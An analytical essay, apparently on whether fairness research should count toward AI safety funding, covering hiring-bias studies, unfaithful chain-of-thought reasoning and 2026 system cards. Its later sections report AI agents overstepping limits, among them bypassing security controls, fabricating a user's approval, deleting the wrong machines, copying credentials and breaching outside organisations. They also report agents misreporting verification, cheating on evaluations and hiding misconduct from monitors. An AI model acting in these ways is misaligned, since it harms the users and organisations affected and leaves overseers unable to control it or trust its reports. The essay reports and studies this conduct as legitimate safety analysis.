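In the first row, giving x any share of the time pushes the minority below zero while the majority stays above it, so the minority is always worst off and the rule gives it what it wants. In the third row, the majority has the same advantage. If the developer doesn't set the zero point, the starting parameters and other accidents of training may determine which outcome occurs.

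Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the worst-off group is the one whose preferred answers are most spread out. This can hold only if the groups' scores have already been made comparable, because adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing how spread out that group's preferred answers are.

A developer could set the score of each group's favourite answer to zero, much as Freedman and colleagues set their highest weight to 1, and then minimise the largest shortfall. In the example, this rule gives x and y equally often. But if the minority chose y 99 times in 100 instead of 90, the rule would give y about 68% of the time, so the minority would gain merely by answering more consistently.

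Ramesh and colleagues avoid the problem of the constant because they compare losses, which depend only on the gap between two scores. But their comparison brings in a different judgement, that a group with a higher loss is worse served. With the logarithmic loss from the kidney study, the lowest loss a model can reach is about 0.69 for a group that splits evenly between x and y, and 0.33 for a group that chooses x nine times in ten. The algorithm would treat the evenly split group as badly served even though neither answer would please more of its members.

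Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons alone may not reveal how satisfied people are. To get their guarantees, they assume that everyone's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. These assumptions are reasonable for preferences about coffee, but harder to defend when one group finds an answer slightly annoying and another finds it degrading.

Even when groups' scores are comparable, someone has to decide that the worst-off group should come first. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the worst-group rule as one extreme in a family of methods for combining people's aims, and Hashimoto and colleagues cite critics who consider Rawls's principle far too averse to risk. They also warn that an adversary's data can easily look like a minority group with high losses. If the raters who wanted bomb instructions counted as a group, the worst-group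 rule could give them a veto over everyone else. Deciding which groups deserve this protection is a clear case of value specification, and preference data cannot settle it.

### Who paid, and what the money bought

Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge an NSF award they list as "NSF-IIS-2147276 FAI". The Fairness in AI programme apparently helped to pay for a method of training general language models. The award number begins with 21, which would fit the programme's final cohort, in 2022. An analyst who read that cohort's descriptions when NSF announced them could hardly have predicted this paper. The US defence research agency DARPA, the Navy, the Air Force and several companies also funded the work.

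Ramesh and colleagues list support for one of them from the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, an EU-funded network, and for another from EPSRC, a British research council. They name no fairness programme. Closely related work thus received fairness money in the United States and safety money in Europe.

The two earlier papers had private funding from Open Philanthropy. If that funding came from its AI safety budget, McAleese's narrow total could include the money that supported work on the worst-group rule.

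This is better evidence for shared methods than the kidney study, where the two fields had only borrowed the same formula. It is much weaker evidence that fairness research helps with control, since an agent that serves every group equally well can still exceed its authority. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which develops training that tolerates faulty feedback, cautions that such robustness doesn't by itself guarantee safe deployment. *Procedural Fairness Failures* recommends audits before deployment, particularly for agents, but its experiments don't go beyond the reward model.

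This work could plausibly contribute to control in one way. Ramesh and colleagues point out that their groups could be topics instead of people, such as helpful and harmful requests. A developer could treat situations in which an agent might exceed its authority as a group, and give them extra weight however rare they are, as Sagawa and colleagues did with blond men. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test this. Someone would have to recognise and label the dangerous situations beforehand, and an agent that behaved well only during training would show a low loss in all of them. A grant to try it on agents could reasonably count towards a narrow total, while a grant to balance a chatbot's answers between countries would count only under the broad definition.

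## Hiring decisions by language models as a test of safety methods

Ramesh and colleagues used a method from fairness research to train language models. Some safety researchers have instead borrowed a problem from the field, using racial and gender bias to test methods that they hope will work on advanced AI. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried two such methods on language models that were screening résumés. They found no sign of the models' bias when they read the models' written reasoning, but they removed most of it by editing the models' internal representations of race and gender.

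### A test in which only the name changes

Economists used this kind of test on employers long before anyone used it on language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

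Researchers test a language model's hiring decisions by submitting the same résumé under two names. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 such pairs to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It treated both candidates the same in the rest, so the gap in acceptance rates is 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points in favor of White names. The name must have caused the gap because nothing else differs within a pair, but a name can suggest class or age as well as race.

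Karvonen and Marks used up to 120 real résumés from information technology and changed the names and pronouns.

### Why instructions against bias stopped working

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, one of which forbade both favoring and harming historically disadvantaged groups. The instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained little else about the job. The racial gap, averaged over all four instructions, was below 2 points in every model, although GPT-4o still favored women by almost 4 points.

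The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favored Black candidates by about 7 to 9 points, despite the same instructions. Four smaller models whose internals are public favored them by 2 to 12 points. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced clear gaps, again in favor of Black candidates and women.

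Nobody has fully explained the gap. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity on Meta's page, but the gap remained when they deleted it. A commenter on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, suggested that models imitate the screening they predict such companies would do. The reply was that this was plausible but didn't explain why gaps often grew when the prompt limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

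High acceptance rates may be part of the explanation. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are near the borderline, so a small preference changes few decisions. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o accepted only about three-quarters of candidates with the simple prompt and had a racial gap of about 1 point. More generally, a model can pass a safety test because the test contains few decisions that a bias could change.

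### Reasoning that leaves out the real influence

AI developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only if the reasoning includes whatever influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman used stereotypes to show that the reasoning may leave out such influences.

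Turpin and colleagues adapted BBQ, a set of questions that measures social bias in language models. A typical question describes two people from different groups, such as an old man and a young one, and asks which of them struggled with a phone. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it's unknown. A model that keeps choosing the old man is relying on a stereotype. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about each person, then swapped it between the two. A model that followed the evidence should have changed its answer. Sometimes the models chose the stereotyped person both times, and in their reasoning they cited the evidence but not the stereotype.

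*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports a similar omission in later models. When a question included two people's genders, GPT-4o and Claude were much more likely to answer that nobody could tell than when the researchers removed the genders. The models cited the question's ambiguity in their explanations and never mentioned gender.

The hiring study tested for this problem in a more realistic task. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced the racial gaps, though GPT-4o's was still almost 4 points. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and they found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason.

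They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name and pronoun changed. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

Some models do mention demographics in their responses. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4.1 Fast often did. For one racial cue, it did so in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned a person's background only to call it irrelevant.

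Screening a résumé is also easy enough that a model may not need to write out its steps. The LessWrong post points out that a complicated plan, such as escaping from a data centre, might require written reasoning that a supervisor could catch. An agent might be able to sabotage research without written reasoning, by choosing slightly worse settings. The hiring results are therefore a better guide to simple hidden influences than to long plans.

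### Editing race and gender inside a model

As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that carries race and gender, using made-up decisions about people from a separate dataset. For each attribute and each layer of the model, they followed these steps:

1. Average the activations for each of two groups, such as people with Black-sounding and White-sounding names.
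2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result, which gives a direction u along which the groups differ.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation to b along u, and leave its position in all perpendicular directions unchanged.

For an activation v, this edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the activation's position along u. If the two groups' averages are at 1 and 3, b is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves to 2. Activations then no longer differ along that direction, whichever name is on the résumé.

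The edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers tried it only on the four open models. The table gives racial gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means a gap in favor of Black candidates. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, after editing | Change in MMLU |
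|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit also worked when the researchers removed names and signaled race through membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, Mistral favored candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse by 7.6 points over those from Georgetown and Emory, so deleting names from résumés would not have prevented the gap. After the edit, it favored the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1 point.

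Karvonen and Marks's statement that editing always reduced bias to below 2.5% is true only of averages over the four instructions, in which opposite gaps can cancel out. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before editing.

The edit also seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient overall. With Meta's details, the model accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Removing only the racial preference should have left the rate between the two original figures. In Mistral, both groups ended at about 33%, close to the original rate for White candidates. An employer might care about the difference in acceptance rates even if both models pass the same fairness test.

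### Removing gender cues that nobody had labelled

In the hiring study, the researchers told their method which attributes to remove. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already tried to remove an unwanted influence without labelling it. They trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by learning gender alone.

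The classifier relied mostly on gender. On new biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features that people can often interpret. They identified the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier's decisions and examined the text that activated each. They judged 55 irrelevant to the job, including some that promoted words associated with women, and switched them off.

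| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last row shows the classifier's performance with data that separated gender from profession. The edited and retrained classifier almost matched this performance without such data. Other researchers have since reused the test. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from more specialised autoencoders.

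Marks and colleagues connect this experiment to a worry about training on human feedback. A supervisor's approval and good behaviour may go together throughout training, as gender and profession did in the biographies, so a model can't learn from rewards which of them to pursue. Features might help to distinguish them, but telling a feature for "true" from one for "what my supervisor believes" could be far harder than seeing that a woman's name is irrelevant to whether she is a professor.

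### Replications and criticism

Research from 2026 supports the claim that many models favor women and Black candidates, but suggests that the gap is often smaller. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on the hiring study's résumés. Five favored women and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names, with gaps of 3 to 5 points, and the models did not cite gender or race in most of the affected decisions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women when reading Japanese résumés, and that instructing them to be neutral made no meaningful difference.

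Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on new résumés and real job postings. All 13 models released since 2024 either had no significant racial gap or favored Black names by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The prompts named real firms, so a company name alone isn't enough to produce a ten-point gap. The prompts left out the culture descriptions and the demand for top candidates, which may partly explain the difference.

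The direction of the bias also depends on the kind of system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of software that retrieves résumés by comparing numerical representations of text. The software favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men did worst.

Neither Arcuschin's team nor Gao's repeated the internal editing, so their results support the finding of bias more than the remedy. Commenters on the LessWrong post also objected that the original study's prompts barely described the work itself, and that nobody had compared editing with further training of the model. An employer would need that comparison to choose between the two remedies. Both objections were accepted in the reply.

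### A known influence and an unknown aim

Bias suits these tests because researchers can change one attribute, hold everything else fixed and count the decisions that change. If any do, researchers know the attribute influenced the model and can check whether a method detects or removes that influence. The reasoning a model gives may also not reflect how it reached its answer on questions that don't involve bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a conference paper on ordinary questions, found that models sometimes answered "yes" both to whether X was bigger than Y and to whether Y was bigger than X, with a plausible argument each time.

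Another reason for using bias, according to the LessWrong post, is that AI companies have worked hard to remove it. If so, the test resembles a future case in which a model hides behaviour that its training discouraged. One commenter objected that companies may have little reason to remove a subtle preference for women and Black candidates. This objection weakens the comparison with hidden misconduct, but not the evidence that a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its decision.

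Researchers can also train a model to have a bias and then look for it. Because they created the bias, they know it influences the model's decisions. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary report, describes a model trained to approve loan applicants based on attributes such as nationality. The model rarely mentioned the attribute in its reasoning.

An unknown aim in an agent is harder to test for. Karvonen and Marks needed examples from two labelled groups to find the direction for race. Researchers cannot collect examples of an agent with and without an aim they have not thought of. Even a correct guess about the aim might not help if it affected the agent's actions only in rare situations, or if no single direction represented it.

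Arcuschin and colleagues partly solved the problem of what to look for. They had a language model read 30 applications and propose attributes that might matter, then tested each by changing it. This uncovered influences the earlier study hadn't looked for, such as one model's preference for Spanish speakers. When the researchers planted secret biases through a model's instructions, the method detected 34 of 40. But the method can't find influences the proposing model doesn't suggest, and its main tests involved single yes-or-no decisions rather than the many steps an agent takes.

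Karvonen and Marks also looked for internal signs that a model that seemed fair in the simple test would become biased in a realistic one. They found a suggestive correlation but considered the evidence too weak for a firm conclusion. A method that reliably predicted such bias would be more useful for advanced agents than one that removes an attribute researchers already suspect of causing it.

### Should a grant for this work count differently?

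Funders of AI safety have paid for some of this research. Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Marks and colleagues list "alignment" grants from the same funder for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and one of them also had an NSF graduate fellowship. Arcuschin's team had support from EPSRC and from an OpenAI programme for alignment research. A total like McAleese's could therefore include these experiments on bias even though it excludes fairness research.

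Under the broad definition, the hiring experiments should be treated the same way as an audit such as Gao and colleagues' study, because both help people find out whether a system works as intended. Under the narrow definition, they should be treated differently. Gao and colleagues measured how 14 models treat job applicants, which is useful to employers and regulators but doesn't provide a new way to inspect or control an agent. Karvonen and Marks tested two methods that safety researchers hope to use on other kinds of misbehaviour.

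An analyst could ask whether a project would still make sense if the researchers replaced race or gender with another unwanted influence. The biography experiment would, because gender was only a convenient example of a misleading cue. Gao and colleagues' audit would lose its purpose. Karvonen and Marks wanted both to make hiring fairer and to test interpretability, so the question doesn't settle how to count their project.

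Applicants could easily add a sentence about advanced AI to a proposal for an ordinary audit, so the proposed experiments are better evidence than the stated motive of whether a grant belongs in the narrow total. A project would be a strong candidate if one team planted an influence in an agent and another team looked for it without knowing what it was. A proposal to remove the influence of race from another résumé screener would be a much weaker candidate.

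## Frontier agents: what a bias score leaves unmeasured

A résumé screener only returns a decision about a candidate, but an agent doing the same job might also search the company's files, write to candidates, change records and run code. People who would leave fairness grants out of a safety total argue that severe risks come from those other actions. A fairness metric compares decisions, so a better score does not mean that an agent will stay within its authority.

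### Two lending agents with the same score

Suppose a bank tests two agents on 200 past loan applications, 100 from each of two groups, and knows who repaid. Both agents approve the same people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who repaid | 60 | 50 |
| Approvals among them | 48 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Applicants who didn't repay | 40 | 50 |
| Approvals among them | 4 (10%) | 5 (10%) |

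Each agent has the same error rates in both groups, so a bank that cares about equal error rates would be satisfied with either. But the agents also have access to the bank's other systems. One records its decisions and stops, while the other uses a manager's login to raise its own lending limit and then deletes the log entry.

A group metric depends on three facts about each applicant: the group g, the outcome y and the decision d. For n applicants, the metric is

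M = f((g₁, y₁, d₁), (g₂, y₂, d₂), …, (gₙ, yₙ, dₙ))

where f is whatever calculation the bank chooses. The groups and outcomes are the same for both agents because the applicants are the same. The decisions are also the same, so M must be the same, whatever f is. The bank could compare approval rates instead of error rates, divide the applicants into smaller groups or test a million applications, and the two scores would still match as long as the agents agreed on every case. A metric for individual fairness has the same limit, because it compares the decisions about similar people.

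The bank could instead record whether an agent oversteps its authority while handling each application, and compare the groups on that. An agent that oversteps in 5% of cases in both groups would have a gap of zero, a perfect score. An agent that oversteps in 0.1% of cases in one group and 0.2% in the other would have a ratio of 0.5, which looks much worse, although it oversteps far less often. The bank needs to know how often the agent oversteps, which it can measure without comparing groups.

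This argument proves that a good bias score can't guarantee good conduct, but the score may still be useful evidence of it. If agents that treat people fairly also tended to respect other limits, a bank could learn something from an agent's bias score about whether it would respect those limits.

### Bias scores and conduct in 2026 models

AI developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives scores for several Anthropic models on BBQ, the set of stereotype questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different test, in which a user gives a name more common among men or women and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o judges whether the answers differ in harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the result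 by ten.

In the table, clear questions are BBQ questions that give enough information to answer, unlike the ambiguous ones. The bias score is in brackets. Zero means no lean, and a negative score means a lean away from stereotypes.

| Model | Ambiguous questions right | Clear questions right | Findings on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.9% (0.04%) | 81.3% (−1.68%) | Weaker than Mythos 5 on broad measures of alignment |
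| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% (0.07%) | 72.1% (−1.37%) | Reckless or destructive actions somewhat less often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% (0.10%) | 84.5% (−1.80%) | Rarely got around restrictions; sometimes knowingly made up missing information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Different test; result in a chart only | Different test; result in a chart only | Exceeded the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, at a low absolute rate |

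OpenAI's card for Sol gives no figure for the model's bias in its text. Anthropic reports no separate BBQ score for Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, because it considers Fable's extra safeguards irrelevant to these questions.

The scores need careful reading even as a measure of bias. BBQ's usual formula for ambiguous questions multiplies a model's error rate by how strongly its errors lean toward the stereotype. If Anthropic used that formula, Mythos 5's score of 0.10% and error rate of about 0.1% mean that most or all of its few errors fitted the stereotype. On the clear questions, Mythos 5 wrongly chose the stereotyped person in 51 of nearly 30,000 cases, and almost all its other errors were refusals to name anyone.

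Mythos 5 behaved less well as an agent. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over most of its internal use of the model, including tests, and found it getting around a restriction to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that its workaround could count as evading security controls, and went ahead. In another, it invented a message in which the user approved a change to an experiment, then made the change. The card also describes an attempt to pass off the model's code as a person's to avoid a second review.

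A rate below 0.01% could still mean up to 100 cases in a million completions, and it counts only what the monitor caught. In tests on Anthropic's own infrastructure, all the Claude models occasionally concealed that they had seen data they had been told not to use. They were less likely to admit using it when the question described this as cheating. Mythos 5 was about as dishonest as the others here, though it volunteered that it had seen leaked information much more often than earlier models did.

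OpenAI took the beginnings of real internal coding sessions and had Sol and GPT-5.5 each continue from the same point. A monitor graded the continuations. Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI also published summaries of real incidents. In one, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. In another, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. OpenAI saw no case in which such conduct was part of a broader plan by Sol.

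An outside test supports this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so the company at least didn't block an unflattering finding.

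More serious cases became public in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions stricter controls on training and evaluation after the incident. Anthropic also disclosed breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the evaluations were misconfigured. The people who set up those evaluations therefore share the blame. Still, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 each answered 99.9% of the ambiguous bias questions correctly, and those scores would not have helped anyone predict the breaches.

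### Why these results can't establish a correlation

A model can have a good bias score and still act deceptively or without authorisation, as these models show. They don't establish whether bias and conduct are related, because rankings of three models on the two measures would match exactly by chance one time in six.

The apparent relationship between bias and alignment changes with the choice of bias score. Anthropic also gives BBQ results for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It judges Mythos Preview slightly better aligned than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 better aligned than all its earlier models except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The scores on ambiguous questions could suggest that fairer models behave better, since Mythos Preview is closest to zero (0.01%) and Sonnet 4.6 is furthest from it (1.41%). But on clear questions, Sonnet 4.6 is closest to zero (−0.67%) and Mythos Preview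 does worse (−1.61%).

The models aren't independent evidence either, since one company trained them all and probably reused much of its data and methods. Four of the five also have ambiguous scores between 0.01% and 0.10%, so there is almost no difference in bias to compare with any difference in conduct. Claude Opus 5 doesn't help much, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports bias results comparable to Opus 4.8's and no new concerning alignment properties.

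The developers also measured conduct in different ways, so nobody can use these cards to rank Sol against Mythos 5. A proper study would give many models from several developers the same bias test and agent tasks. It would need to include some models with poor bias scores, which are now hard to find among leading systems.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention reducing bias as a cause. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as it did in the Sol study, it could have missed more of Astra's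 misconduct.

### Christiano's distinction

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on training agents from human preferences, argued for keeping the subjects apart in a 2022 post, *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to build "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" and present them as alignment's great successes. People annoyed by the systems might come to think that alignment meant making AI inoffensive, and turn against it.

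This worry also applies to spending totals. If a safety total includes fairness grants, a legislator who welcomed the 2025 cuts to diversity-related research may decide to cut "AI safety" too. This risk to safety research's reputation is a reason to list the two kinds of grant separately, but it is not evidence about whether fairness research makes agents easier to control.

Analysts can get more use from Christiano's distinction by applying it to techniques. He uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. One operator may want a cautious chatbot and another a blunt one, and both can use preference learning to get it. A grant to improve preference learning could therefore count as alignment research even if the researchers tested their method on biased answers, while a grant to make one chatbot less offensive with existing techniques would not. The distinction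 excludes many fairness grants, but not all.

In a reply, the researcher Stephen Casper accepted the point about backlash but disagreed with the more general idea that work on existential safety doesn't overlap with work on present systems. Three similar replies apply to the argument from the two lending agents: the argument would also exclude much accepted safety research, even an obedient agent needs someone to state its values and limits, and training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere.

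### The same argument against robustness research

Suppose two agents label blurred photographs instead of processing loan applications. Both label every photograph correctly, but one also uses a manager's login. A robustness test gives both the same score because it only compares labels with right answers. Anyone who excludes fairness grants because a fairness metric can't tell two such agents apart should exclude grants for robust image classifiers for the same reason.

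The Federation of American Scientists estimates that excluding robustness grants on the same grounds would remove about three times as much of the National Science Foundation's computing grant money as excluding fairness grants does. Keeping robustness grants in the total while dropping fairness grants needs another justification, such as evidence that robustness methods transfer better to agents.

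The argument does not apply to some robustness research. A guarantee that a delivery drone will stay two metres from people limits what the drone does, and a researcher can test it directly. The test would distinguish that drone from one that flew closer. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on which actions a project measures, which the label "robustness" or "fairness" does not reliably show.

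Taken literally, though, the argument excludes too much, including tests of misconduct, because no finite test can distinguish two agents that behave identically during the test and differently afterwards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 can often identify a test when asked. OpenAI found that, on a set of evaluations, Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did. Such models could behave better in tests than in use. Amsterdam's welfare model had a simpler version of this problem when its fairness result did not hold for live applications.

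Opponents of counting fairness grants can answer that a misconduct test gives an agent the chance to misbehave. It samples the relevant actions, however imperfectly, while a bias test usually gives the agent no tools. This is a good answer, but it makes the case against inclusion a matter of degree. A fairness project that observed agents working with real files and permissions would produce much better evidence about control than a comparison of approval rates, and an analyst should be willing to count it.

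### Limits that somebody has to state

An agent that always obeyed would still need someone to choose its goals, as the hospital example showed, and to set its limits. In one test case about limits, a user asked Mythos 5 to infer people's ethnicity from the selfies they had submitted to prove their identity, and to apply different fraud checks to different groups. A perfectly obedient agent would have built this system, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 rejected the whole design on the grounds that it was illegal in major jurisdictions, easy for fraudsters to exploit and unable to solve the problem.

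To train or test a model for such refusals, a developer must know which differences in treatment are wrong. Fairness researchers have studied that question in detail, and their work could help developers decide when an agent should refuse. This is a reason to count some fairness research as value specification for agents, though it doesn't apply to most studies of loan models.

However, much of the misconduct in the system cards concerned permission, not the treatment of groups. OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour partly to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, and it searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine without the user's authorisation. A developer could prevent this by stating more clearly what "keep it running" permits and by training the model to ask when it is unsure.

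OpenAI already does something similar for agents that operate a computer. It gives the model a written policy on which actions need the user's confirmation, and developers can adjust the policy. In OpenAI's tests, Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 on confirming financial transactions and 0.93 on a more general set. Writing such a policy is also specification, but it resembles security work more than fairness research. Agents' need for limits is therefore a reason to count research on setting limits, but it is a reason to count a fairness grant only when the limit concerns how an agent treats people.

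### Narrow training with broad effects

We assumed that the two lending agents behaved differently outside the test. In a real language model, the same training shapes both the tested decisions and everything else the model does, so a change in one can spread to the other. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where the assistant's answers contained security flaws it didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code.

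On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In one comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The first model seems to have picked up something about the intention behind the answers, which looked like deceiving the user.

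Later researchers found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried to sabotage AI safety research. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour in misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples.

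Supporters of counting fairness grants could argue from these results that if learning to deceive users about code makes a model worse in general, learning to discriminate may do so too, and learning to treat people fairly may make it better. The claim about discrimination is a reasonable guess, but the claim about fairness is weaker, because removing one fault from a model that already mostly behaves well is different from correcting a model that bad training has damaged.

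None of these experiments trained a model to be less biased and then checked whether it overstepped its authority less often. Karvonen and Marks came closer by removing the influence of race and gender from hiring decisions, but the side effect they measured was a change in general knowledge. In a direct test, researchers would train some copies of an agent to make fairer decisions and give other copies the same amount of unrelated training. They would then put all the copies in situations where breaking a rule would help to finish a task, and count how often each copy broke it.

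The number of trials a study needs depends heavily on how its tasks are designed. If agents break rules in 0.01% of ordinary completions, researchers would need about 470,000 completions from each group of agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% drop in that rate. In staged tasks that tempt 5% of agents to break a rule, about 900 trials per group would be enough, which a university could afford.

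The researchers would also need to vary how they reduced bias. Training that penalises only visible prejudice might teach a model to hide it, since models already leave race and gender out of their written reasoning when these affect a decision. An agent that learned to conceal one influence might conceal others, and its bias score could improve while its conduct got worse. A grant to test this would belong in a narrow safety total whatever the result, because the researchers would be measuring what the agents did with their authority.
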